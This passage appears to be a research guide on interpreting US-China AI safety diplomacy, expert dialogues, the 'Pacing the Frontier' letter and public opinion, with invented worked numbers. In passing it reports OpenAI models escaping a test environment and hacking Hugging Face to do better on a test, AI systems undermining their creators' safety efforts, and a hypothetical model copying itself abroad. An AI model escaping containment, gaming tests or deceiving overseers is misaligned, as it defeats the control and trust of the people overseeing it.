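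In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that a general approves a whole campaign while AI chooses the targets. Until a Chinese text confirms the agreement, a researcher should record it as Bessent's account.

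### Two worked examples

China's September 24 readout reports Xi's words to Trump as the foreign ministry edited them for foreign governments and the press. Its passages on AI score as follows.

| Passage | Threat | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries may compete but may cooperate even more | 0 | 1 |
| They should use each other's strengths, "not guard against each other" | 0 | 0 |
| They can exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | 1 | 0 |
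| They can jointly prevent misuse and abuse of AI | 1 | 0 |
| "AI must be kept under human control" | 2 | 0 |
| AI should be people-centred and serve human progress | 0 | 0 |
| **Whole text** | **2** | **1** |

The text contains no offer of restraint. Its threat score depends on one sentence, which states a rule without mentioning that people might lose control, so a strict coder could give it a 1. The line about guarding against each other scores 0 on both scales but may be the most self-interested part of the passage. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that China was criticising American export controls at the time. If the United States stopped guarding against China, it would presumably sell China better chips. Coders should therefore also note what the speaker would gain if the other side agreed.

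Bessent gave his speech on November 10 to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an organisation that promotes ties between the two countries, a week before travelling to Shenzhen. The table scores the passages on AI that The Straits Times quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

| Passage | Threat | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings | 1 | 0 |
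| The two sides expect to compare ways of testing advanced models before release | 2 | 0 |
| Human judgment should stay "firmly in command" | 2 | 0 |
| They will alert each other to serious incidents | 1 | 0 |
| They must reconcile competition with the responsibilities of leadership | 0 | 1 |
| They should have no illusions about their differences | 0 | 1 |
| **Whole text** | **2** | **1** |

This speech contains both views, which a single "cooperative" or "hostile" score would hide. The passage on testing scores 2 because it concerns models the two countries build themselves. Bessent also offered no restraint. Comparing test methods could make each country's models safer without slowing their development.

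The speech gets the same scores as the Chinese readout and very different ones from Bessent's remark in September. The audience and the coming summit explain the difference more simply than a change of mind would. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he endorsed human involvement in military decisions in the CNBC interview after the summit, and also said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Scoring more of his remarks to similar audiences would show whether his views have changed.

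### Shared danger or advantage

This record has two main interpretations. One is that each government accepts that AI endangers both countries. The other is that each talks about safety to gain an advantage, such as better chips for China or a secure lead for the United States.

Statements can't decide between them, because both kinds of government would make them. Suppose that a government that accepts the shared danger calls for human control of AI 95% of the time, and that one seeking only advantage does so 85% of the time. These numbers are invented. A researcher who starts out undecided and then hears such a call should put the chance of real acceptance at

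0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%

which is hardly more than the 50% she started with. Costly acts tell her much more. If 30% of governments that accept the danger would impose a costly limit on their own AI companies, compared with 5% of those seeking advantage, seeing such a limit would raise the chance to 86%. Seeing no limit would lower it only to 42%, because most governments avoid costly limits whatever they believe.

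Trump's cancelled order is stronger evidence than a lack of limits. His officials had a measure ready, caution and the lead over China appeared to conflict, and he chose the lead. This doesn't show that he sees no danger, since someone who took the danger seriously but also valued the lead might do the same. Other officials also took some risks seriously enough to act. In April, Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve called in Wall Street's chief executives to warn them about the hacking abilities of an Anthropic model.

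The kind of danger also matters. When Bessent announced the talks in May, he said they aimed to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Fudan University cites reports that Trump's team also wanted a channel to avoid accidental conflict. Two governments can work on both problems while still competing as hard as they can. Only the fear of losing control of their own AI gives them a reason to slow down, and so far they have addressed it mostly in general phrases about human control.

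On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. This fits the advantage reading, but a government that feared all advanced AI might also want fewer chips in a rival's hands. A clearer test is whether Washington offered to relax the controls in return for Chinese limits that inspectors could check. A government that accepted the shared danger would have good reason to make that trade, while one that wanted the lead for its own sake would refuse it.

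No such offer appears in the accounts of the 2026 meetings. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that chip controls didn't come up in May, according to CSIS. When Trump signalled in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, he doesn't seem to have asked for limits on AI either. Neither a government worried mainly about dangerous AI nor one that cared only about winning would be likely to allow such sales without getting something in return. Commercial and trade interests probably explain a good deal of American chip policy.

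China's behaviour is just as easy to misread. It has bought few or no H200 chips, which may slow its AI development. But according to Fudan University, Trump said this was because the Chinese "want to develop their own". If he is right, any slowdown is part of the rivalry.

The next table lists conduct that would tell the two readings apart.

| Conduct | If the government accepts a shared danger | If it seeks only advantage |
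|---|---|---|
| Rules for its own AI companies | Accepts some that cost it speed | Drops them when they threaten its position |
| American chip controls | Offers to ease them in return for verified Chinese limits | Tightens them and offers nothing |
| China's response to the controls | Discusses limits while the controls stay | Makes better chips the price of safety talks |
| AI accidents at home | Reports them, even embarrassing ones | Reports little and asks a lot |

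China agreed to the dialogue while the chip controls stayed in force, which is slight evidence that it sees AI as a shared danger. But Geopolitechs argues that China treated the Geneva talks mainly as a way to steady relations with the United States, much like earlier talks on climate. A government that wants calmer relations will agree to discuss AI whether or not it fears the technology.

Each side can also see the other's interest in safety as weakness. Bessent described the Chinese as "substantially behind us" when he announced the talks, and Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing. If leaders on both sides think this way, each may expect to get better terms by waiting.

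### What an alert channel commits the two countries to

The September agreement set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The fact sheet doesn't define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Americans had proposed alerts about incidents that threaten national security, wording that leaves each government to decide what qualifies.

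Suppose a model at a Chinese company copies itself onto servers abroad. Beijing could use the channel to tell Washington that this was an accident, which might keep the Americans from mistaking it for an attack. But Beijing could also decide that the event wasn't serious enough to report, or wait a month to report it. Even if Beijing warned Washington promptly, the company could keep training the same model.

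People who want the channel to last have mostly argued for keeping it this weak. Logogram's July 2026 proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recommended a voluntary channel for communication only, with no enforceable commitments. It would cover malfunctions, theft and loss of control, but not hostile acts by either state. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that the two countries have kept risk talks going when they met regularly, kept the scope narrow and both saw some value in taking part. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep export controls out of the talks. That would probably make the dialogue more durable, but it would also rule out trading chips for limits, and such a trade could show what each government really wants.

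China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, has published doubts about the value of an incident hotline, given the problems with earlier crisis lines. An unanswered call during a crisis could even make things worse, because silence would look like guilt. Using the line regularly for minor matters would at least show that someone answers it.

For the channel to lead to mutual restraint, the two governments would have to define incidents, require each other to report them, agree to stop or limit certain kinds of AI development, and check compliance. American officials have tried to rule out steps toward this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, responded to the September agreement by warning against any "drift toward global governance".

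The promises on nuclear weapons and military decisions come closer to restraint than the channel does, because both governments are supposed to have accepted limits on their own conduct. But the limits apply to how they use AI, not what they build, so a country could keep both promises while training a system that nobody can control.

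## Reading what scientists and AI companies say, and the records of unofficial dialogues

Some scientists and AI company employees have gone further than the US or Chinese government. Prominent Chinese and Western scientists have called for bans on AI systems that copy or improve themselves, and more than 1,000 employees of American AI companies have asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development internationally. Many well-informed people therefore see AI as a shared threat. But these texts can't show how common that view is among experts, because people who disagreed could decline to attend or sign.

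### Who goes to unofficial dialogues

Unofficial dialogues mostly involve academics, think-tank researchers and retired officials. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe travelling to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control. Kelly had worked on the National Security Council staff, and Beall had directed AI strategy at a Pentagon AI centre. They met researchers, officials and company representatives, often over meals or in private.

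Participants in unofficial dialogues can test an idea without committing their governments to it, but this also makes it easier for them to agree. Organisers tend to invite people who already care about AI risk, and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to fly to China to discuss it. Most participants, such as professors, would also lose little if governments limited AI, whereas a president might give up a military lead. Drafters then look for wording that everyone present can accept, which leaves many of the remaining disagreements out of the text.

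Statements from unofficial dialogues usually show more agreement than exists between the governments. Kelly and his co-authors returned from China convinced that making common cause on AI risks was "not a concession". That same spring, according to Transformer, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

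The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the best-known series of these unofficial dialogues in 2023. IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists four meetings.

| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI developer should cross |
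| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety tests, red lines that others can verify, and AI that is safe by design |

The Beijing red lines come closest to mutual restraint, because they limit what countries build as well as how they use it. The scientists wanted to prohibit the development of AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. In Venice they proposed that developers show their own country's authorities that their systems won't cross these lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Chinese respondents who prefer national rules might like that more than foreign inspections.

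The Shanghai statement, the latest on the list, concerns deception. Its signatories warned that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. The organisers reported that officials had "expressed enthusiasm" for the earlier Beijing statement, but this may have been the politeness that officials usually show distinguished guests.

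The website lists 78 signatures from 47 people on the first three statements. Eleven people signed all three, so a researcher shouldn't count each statement as an independent sample of expert opinion. Four of the 47 worked for the Safe AI Forum, the organisation that supports the dialogues.

A few signatories did have a commercial stake in the red lines. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only employee of a leading Western AI company to sign any of the three statements. But even company signatories stood to lose only if governments turned the red lines into law.

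### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. The two institutions have also published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", shows why work on terminology is needed.

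The Tsinghua researchers' own proposals are more modest than the red lines. Xiao Qian suggests a channel for major AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. Sun Chenghao would extend the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic weapons, but thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Neither proposes limits on building more powerful AI.

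Xiao writes that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is going. She is in a good position to know what participants think, but they are the people most likely to share her concerns.

### Whether the dialogues influenced governments

Several ideas from these dialogues later appeared in official positions.

| Idea | In the dialogues | In official positions |
|---|---|---|
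| Losing control of AI is an international risk | Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023; Xi, July 2026 |
| Countries should prepare for AI emergencies | Venice, September 2024 | Xi, July 2026; incident channel, September 2026 |
| The two countries should discuss safety testing | Xiao, June 2026 | Bessent, November 2026 |
| Human control should extend beyond nuclear weapons | Sun, June 2026 | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 |
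| Nobody should build AI that improves or replicates itself autonomously | Beijing, March 2024 | No agreement between the two governments |

The governments have taken up the ideas that required the least of them, but the order of events doesn't show that the dialogues influenced them. In the first row, for example, IDAIS dates the Ditchley Park meeting to October 31, 2023. The next day, countries including the United States and China issued the Bletchley Declaration, which also recognised the risk of losing control. Diplomats had presumably settled most of its wording before the scientists' statement came out, so the two texts probably drew on the same earlier ideas.

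Chinese leaders also hear from scientists at home. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 about losing control of AI that improves itself. MIRI dates China's willingness to engage on global AI governance to 2017 or earlier, at least six years before the first IDAIS meeting. Several other groups had proposed something similar to the incident channel.

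To show that a dialogue influenced officials, a researcher would need a distinctive proposal that was missing from earlier official texts, and evidence, such as drafts or interviews, that the officials who adopted it got it from the dialogue. The researcher could also compare how often governments adopt proposals from the dialogues and similar ones from groups that had no access to officials. If governments adopted 6 of 20 from the dialogues and 5 of 20 from the other groups, the dialogues probably added little. Even a large difference might arise because well-connected participants propose what they know officials already plan to do.

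### Looking for agreement in domestic documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground between China and the United States in documents that each country's government and companies wrote mainly for readers at home. They left out international declarations, which avoids some of the politeness of joint statements. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, read them in the original languages and marked 430 passages about AI risks or ways of governing AI. Two researchers then independently judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject.

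| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems, too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, AI that people can't interpret | Model evaluations, audits, licensing, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Liability, risk assessments, disclosure |

The strong overlaps are on subjects where neither country has to give up an advantage. The researchers found some concern about self-replication and escape from human control in Chinese documents, but much more discussion of them in American ones. Agreement on a subject could also be shallow. Both countries' documents mentioned dangerous chemicals, for example, but a Chinese state-linked think tank classed them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography.

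The results are a useful list of topics for talks, but they don't show what limits either country would accept. They are also dated, because many of the American passages came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Executive agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, while companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese ones, so some comparisons are really between American officials and Chinese companies. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate a formal measure of reliability such as kappa.

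### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces the full text. The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this kind of AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

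A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to do better on a test. This probably helped the letter attract signatures. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison gives a total of 1,324 a few days later.

| Employer | Signers on July 28 | Share of all signers | Estimated share of staff who signed |
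|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | – |
| Others | 18 | 2% | – |

The last column comes from a slightly later count that Zvi quotes, which used LinkedIn for staff numbers. Google's figure is probably too high, because the staff number seems to cover only its AI lab, DeepMind, while the signers include people from other parts of Google. The letter provides very little evidence about Chinese developers, since almost all the signers work for four American companies.

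The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg complained the same day that rival laboratories' talk was full of "doom". Researchers should therefore record Meta employees' signatures separately from the company's position.

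The signers concede that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. This implies that none is likely to slow down alone and that they will need new tools to do so together. On the scale for official texts, the letter scores 2 for threat, because it concerns AI that any country might build, and 1 for rivalry.

The signatories disagree about what should happen next, which a count of signatures would not show. Zvi quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he prefers a plan to panic, though he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful.

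### Objections about China and self-interest

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports the main objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. His question is a good argument against unilateral restraint, which the signers didn't propose. But they didn't explain how to persuade China to join or how to check its compliance. Dean Ball, who signed from OpenAI, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with.

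Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". They could, but Roussel and colleagues showed with their model that conditional restraint is a consistent position. However, a company can hold that position indefinitely without giving anything up.

Other critics suspect that large companies want rules that keep out smaller competitors. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that he signed because he agreed with the statement and that the signers he knows are sincere. He is probably right about them, but sincere people can still favour rules that help their employers. A better test is whether the companies support limits that would hurt them more than their competitors.

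Actions that require a company to give something up are stronger evidence than signatures. Altman said that OpenAI had paused model training after the Hugging Face breach, although a company might do that after any serious security failure. On September 12 the four largest AI laboratories went beyond the letter and endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also put off going public that year while it continued its safety work. But the industry's proposals still depended on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation.

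### The same industry's race argument

AI companies had spent years telling Washington that it was in a race with China. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's later submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in part to argue for looser copyright rules.

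Companies have used the race argument to support opposite policies. Amodei has used it to call for tighter chip controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology. Because companies use the argument for whatever policy suits them, it is weak evidence of what a speaker believes. But Transformer's article argues that the race is overstated, so it may leave out cases where companies lobbied without mentioning China.

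Amodei again asked for tighter chip controls the day before the letter came out, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). He may score high on both scales. As with governments, it would help to know whether he would trade the controls for verified Chinese limits.

Researchers should also check whether the companies' lobbying changed after July. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund in 2025 to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". If companies that endorsed the letter keep telling legislators that safety rules would help China win, the letter deserves less weight.

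### Correcting for selection

The first step is to list everyone the organisers invited, everyone who attended and everyone who declined to sign, because those who attend may not represent those invited. In an invented example, organisers invite 100 experts, of whom 40 fear losing control of AI. If 60% of the fearful experts and 10% of the others attend, 80% of attendees fear losing control, compared with 40% of those invited.

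| | Fear losing control | Don't | Share who fear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Attended | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Signed | 23 | 1 | 96% |

If a researcher knows the share of attendees who hold a view (p), and how many times likelier people with that view were to attend (r), she can estimate its share among everyone invited:

share among invitees = p / [p + r × (1 − p)]

With p = 80% and r = 6, this gives the correct 40%. Estimating r requires asking at least some of the people who stayed away what they think. The formula also fails for a unanimous statement, because when p is 100% the result is 100% whatever r is, so the researcher needs private answers from attendees as well as their signatures.

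A researcher should also note who has access to decision-makers. Someone who can phone a minister may affect policy more than 1,000 engineers can, even if hardly any experts share that person's view. Access helps predict what governments will do, but not how common a view is.

To find that out, researchers need to survey a defined population, such as everyone who published at a major AI conference in the past year. They would sample people at random from that population in both countries and ask them about each version of restraint, from acting alone to a verified treaty. The well-paid professionals in Lundgren and Tallberg's elite group can't represent these experts.

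The same approach would work inside a company. About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed the letter, so support among all staff could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Suppose researchers invited a random sample of employees to answer anonymously, 60% replied, and 70% of those supported the letter. Support in the sample would then be between 42% (60% × 70%), if none of the people who didn't reply supported the letter, and 82%, if all of them did. That range is still wide, but its lower end is more than four times the share who signed.

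## Finding out whether leaders shape public opinion on AI or are bound by it

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but in 2026 their president refused to slow it down. If people mostly adopt their leaders' positions, today's polls on an AI treaty are a poor guide to how much support it would have after a president signed it. If people mostly decide for themselves, the polls are a better guide, and a president who goes against them takes a political risk.

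Experiments support both the view that leaders shape public opinion and the view that they are bound by it, under different conditions. Experts and politicians change minds most easily on subjects the parties don't yet fight over. Voters probably constrain politicians most on subjects they care about. Few voters ranked AI as their top issue in 2026, so President Trump could ignore the majorities who favored caution. For the same reason, he could probably have signed an agreement with China without much public resistance.

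### Two accounts of where opinions come from

The political scientist John Zaller argued that people who know little about a policy rely on elite cues, the positions of politicians and other prominent figures. In his account, well-informed people move towards the leaders' view when both parties agree, and people follow their own side when the parties disagree. Adam Berinsky extended this account to war. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) reports that in his experiment, the parties' positions affected support for a hypothetical American intervention in South Korea, but information about casualties had no clear effect.

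Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff think this account gives voters too little credit. Kertzer co-wrote a post for the Weatherhead Center, *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, that gives an example from 2014. The Senate unanimously blamed Hamas for that summer's fighting in Gaza, and prominent Democrats defended Israel. But in a Pew poll, only 29% of Democrats blamed Hamas, while 26% blamed Israel.

Kertzer and Zeitzoff ran five experiments on about 4,500 Americans between 2014 and 2016. People read an invented news article about a policy debate, such as whether to station more forces in Asia as China grew stronger. The researchers randomly varied whether politicians in Washington supported the policy and whether other people taking the survey did. Other respondents' views consistently moved people's answers, while politicians' views did so only on some issues. People's existing attitudes to military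 force and to America's role in the world were more strongly related to their answers than either cue was. The published version, *A Bottom‐Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (Kertzer and Zeitzoff, 2017), describes cues from peers as at least as strong as those from politicians.

The comparison with existing attitudes may understate politicians' influence. The researchers could assign cues at random but not values, and some people may hold hawkish values because they have listened to hawkish politicians for years. One sentence in an article is also a weak substitute for months of presidential speeches. The result about peers matters for pollsters because a published poll is a peer cue. News that 80% of voters want careful AI development could raise the figure in the next poll.

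Other research finds that party leaders have more influence. Alley (2023) divided each party's supporters into groups according to their isolationism and their willingness to use force. Cues from a party's own politicians changed attitudes to military alliances in most of these groups, although some people held rigid views.

### When a cue changes minds

In 2012, Guisinger and Saunders ran nine experiments at once on about 2,000 Americans. For each foreign policy question, they randomly assigned people to one of four groups. The control group read only a description of the issue. The other three also read expert advice, attributed to experts with no party in one group, to Democrats in another and to Republicans in the third. The advice was the same in all three, so differences between them show the effect of the messenger.

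The table gives the results for three of the issues. The last three columns show the change in agreement in percentage points, and an asterisk marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

| Advice | Respondents | Agree without advice | Experts with no party | Democratic experts | Republican experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't retaliate against China over its currency | Democrats | 13% | +23 | +16 | +12 |
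| | Republicans | 8% | +16 | +18 | +20 |
| Move naval forces towards China | Democrats | 38% | +7 | +9 | −1* |
| | Republicans | 56% | +9 | −6* | +5* |
| Limit greenhouse gases through "cap and trade" | Democrats | 58% | +1* | 0* | −11 |
| | Republicans | 18% | 0* | 0* | +11 |

On China's currency, few people in either party agreed with the experts at first, but advice from any source persuaded people in both. On cap and trade, a market in emission permits, the parties were already far apart. Advice from Republican experts won over some Republicans but reduced support among Democrats, even though most Democrats already favoured the policy.

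Guisinger and Saunders conclude that information can persuade people until an issue divides the parties, after which only party labels work. Their claim about divided issues rests on just two cases, cap and trade and air strikes on Iran. The parties hardly differed on intervening in Syria, but information still barely moved opinion, perhaps because Americans were tired of war. Deep distrust of China could make opinion on an AI treaty equally hard to move.

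Neutral experts still look able to persuade both parties about AI by itself. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted in February and March. In it, 20% said Republicans handle AI better and 19% said Democrats do, while 33% thought both were inadequate and 24% saw little difference. But the parties differ by 33 points on whether to engage with China, about as much as they did on Iran in 2012. An AI agreement with China combines the two subjects, so a pollster should first measure the party gap among people who have read no endorsement.

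### Whether politicians fear voters

Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, tested whether public opinion constrains leaders by surveying politicians. In 2015 they contacted 288 current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and 87 answered. The members read a scenario in which armed terrorists had entered Israel from Lebanon through a tunnel and the government was considering an attack on their bases. Some were told that more than 75% of voters wanted the attack, and others that more than 75% opposed it. Members were more willing to attack when told that the public was in favour. They also expected a government that defied the public to suffer serious political damage.

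In separate surveys, Israeli and American voters chose between hypothetical parties or candidates. Security policy influenced their choices as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. Voters can therefore affect policy by replacing politicians as well as by making them fear losing office.

The Knesset evidence has limits. The study's *Supplementary Information* shows that 76% of the answers came from former members, who no longer answered to voters. With about 43 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 21 points, so the study could reliably detect only large effects. The scenario also described demonstrations, letters to representatives and constant news coverage, which made the public's view obvious. American senators get no such signal about an AI treaty, because so few voters name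 AI as a top issue. Politicians can also be wrong about what voters want, so researchers should ask them to estimate public opinion before asking how they would vote.

### Why a hawk may find an agreement easier to sell

Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, visited China in 1972 with little opposition at home. The usual explanation is that voters know less about foreign affairs than leaders do. A dove wants to cooperate in any case, so voters can't tell whether the moment is right or the dove is too eager. A hawk would normally avoid a deal, so voters infer that this one must be worth having. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) found in survey experiments that hawks are better placed at home than doves to start reconciliation with an enemy.

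Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that doves can also get agreements approved, but at a higher price. In their model, each politician values military spending as follows:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources spent on the military and f is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for everything else, and the second is what the country gains from its strength relative to the rival. Hawks have a higher g because they care more about that gain.

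Suppose the country spends 15% and its rival 10%. A dove with a g of 0.4 wants to cut spending to 10%, even if the rival cuts nothing. A hawk with a g of 0.9 wants to raise it to 20%. If the hawk signs a treaty that cuts spending, the Senate can infer that he expects the rival to comply. The Senate can infer much less from the dove's signature, because she wants to cut spending anyway.

A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who knows the subject and whom others trust. In exchange for his endorsement, she usually offers more spending on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. His colleagues can still learn from what he accepted, because he would have demanded more if he thought the rival would cheat.

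Two similar treaties with Russia illustrate the difference. The Senate approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty unanimously. Barack Obama's New START passed by only 71 votes to 26 in 2010, after he had committed $85 billion over ten years to modernising nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain over the SALT II treaty in 1979. He had requested 3% annual growth in the defence budget, Senator Sam Nunn wanted 4–5%, and Carter offered about 4% that December. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later, and Carter withdrew the treaty.

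The hawk's advantage is only one possible explanation. Russia had invaded Georgia between the Bush and Obama treaties, and Republicans stood to gain from denying Obama a success. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of partisanship is hard to distinguish from real hawkishness. Senators were the people who needed convincing, and voters played a small part, since 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START just before the vote.

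### If Trump or a Democrat signed an AI agreement

Trump has repeatedly put America's lead over China ahead of caution on AI, so if he accepted limits, many people might conclude that the danger was serious and that China would comply. Republican voters seem willing to follow him. Most Republicans in ARI's poll supported him negotiating an AI agreement with China, although the question didn't say what the agreement would contain. But Trump has allowed sales of advanced chips to China, so sceptics could see an AI agreement as one more trade deal. Democrats mostly favour engagement with China, but some might turn against an agreement because it was Trump's, as some Republicans turned against cap and trade once Democrats backed it.

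A Democratic president would find it harder to get a treaty approved, because it needs two-thirds of the Senate and she would have to win over Republicans, probably through a respected hawk. Endorsements from Republican senators might do less to persuade the public, because Kertzer and Zeitzoff found that Trump voters paid less attention to party leaders in Washington.

She might also struggle to find something to offer. Obama could win support for cuts in one kind of weapon by modernising others. The obvious offers on AI are more money for military AI, more data centres or tighter controls on chips. The first two could weaken the treaty, because the same chips can train both military systems and the powerful general systems it would limit. Tighter chip controls could drive China away. She could avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, but her successor could drop that more easily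 than a treaty.

China's preference between the two is unclear. Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that foreign governments like to deal with elected hawks because hawks can win support at home. He also cites research in which a dove's sincere interest in diplomacy makes her a more attractive partner. Chinese leaders could believe that Trump was better able to deliver an agreement but doubt that he meant to keep it.

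### What happened in 2026

The executive order that Trump called off in May 2026 would have let companies submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied him against it. Sacks worried that a later administration would make the tests compulsory.

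Many of Trump's supporters wanted the opposite. That same week, more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, 79% wanted the government to test models before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security.

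A few people with access to the president therefore defeated a measure weaker than the one most of his party's voters wanted. This is good evidence that public opinion didn't bind him, but it doesn't show why. The institute published its poll the day after he called off the order, so he may not have known what Republicans thought. He may have known but realised that few of them would base their vote on the issue. Or he may have expected voters to punish him more for losing to China than for skipping safety tests, in which case concern about voters did influence him.

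Republican voters hadn't simply adopted Trump's position either. In September, 54% of them told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. But they could still have been following a leader, because prominent Republicans disagreed and voters could have sided with Bannon instead of Sacks. A better test would be to interview the same Republicans before and after Trump took a clear position on an agreement. If those who followed politics most closely moved furthest towards his position, they were probably following his lead.

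Campaign groups that support AI safety did well in November's midterm elections, and the industry's groups did poorly, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Politicians who noticed may now be more reluctant to oppose safety rules. But according to the same article, AI decided few votes outside some local races. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so any group that backed mostly Democrats would have looked successful. To find out whether the groups' support helped, researchers would have to compare the candidates who received it with similar candidates in similar districts who didn't.

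The magazine Reason reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The bill is weak evidence that voters constrain Congress, because any member can easily introduce one. Sanders and Casar may have been trying to create public demand instead of responding to it. Cosponsors from closely contested seats would be better evidence that politicians thought the issue could win votes.

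### An experiment on an agreement with China

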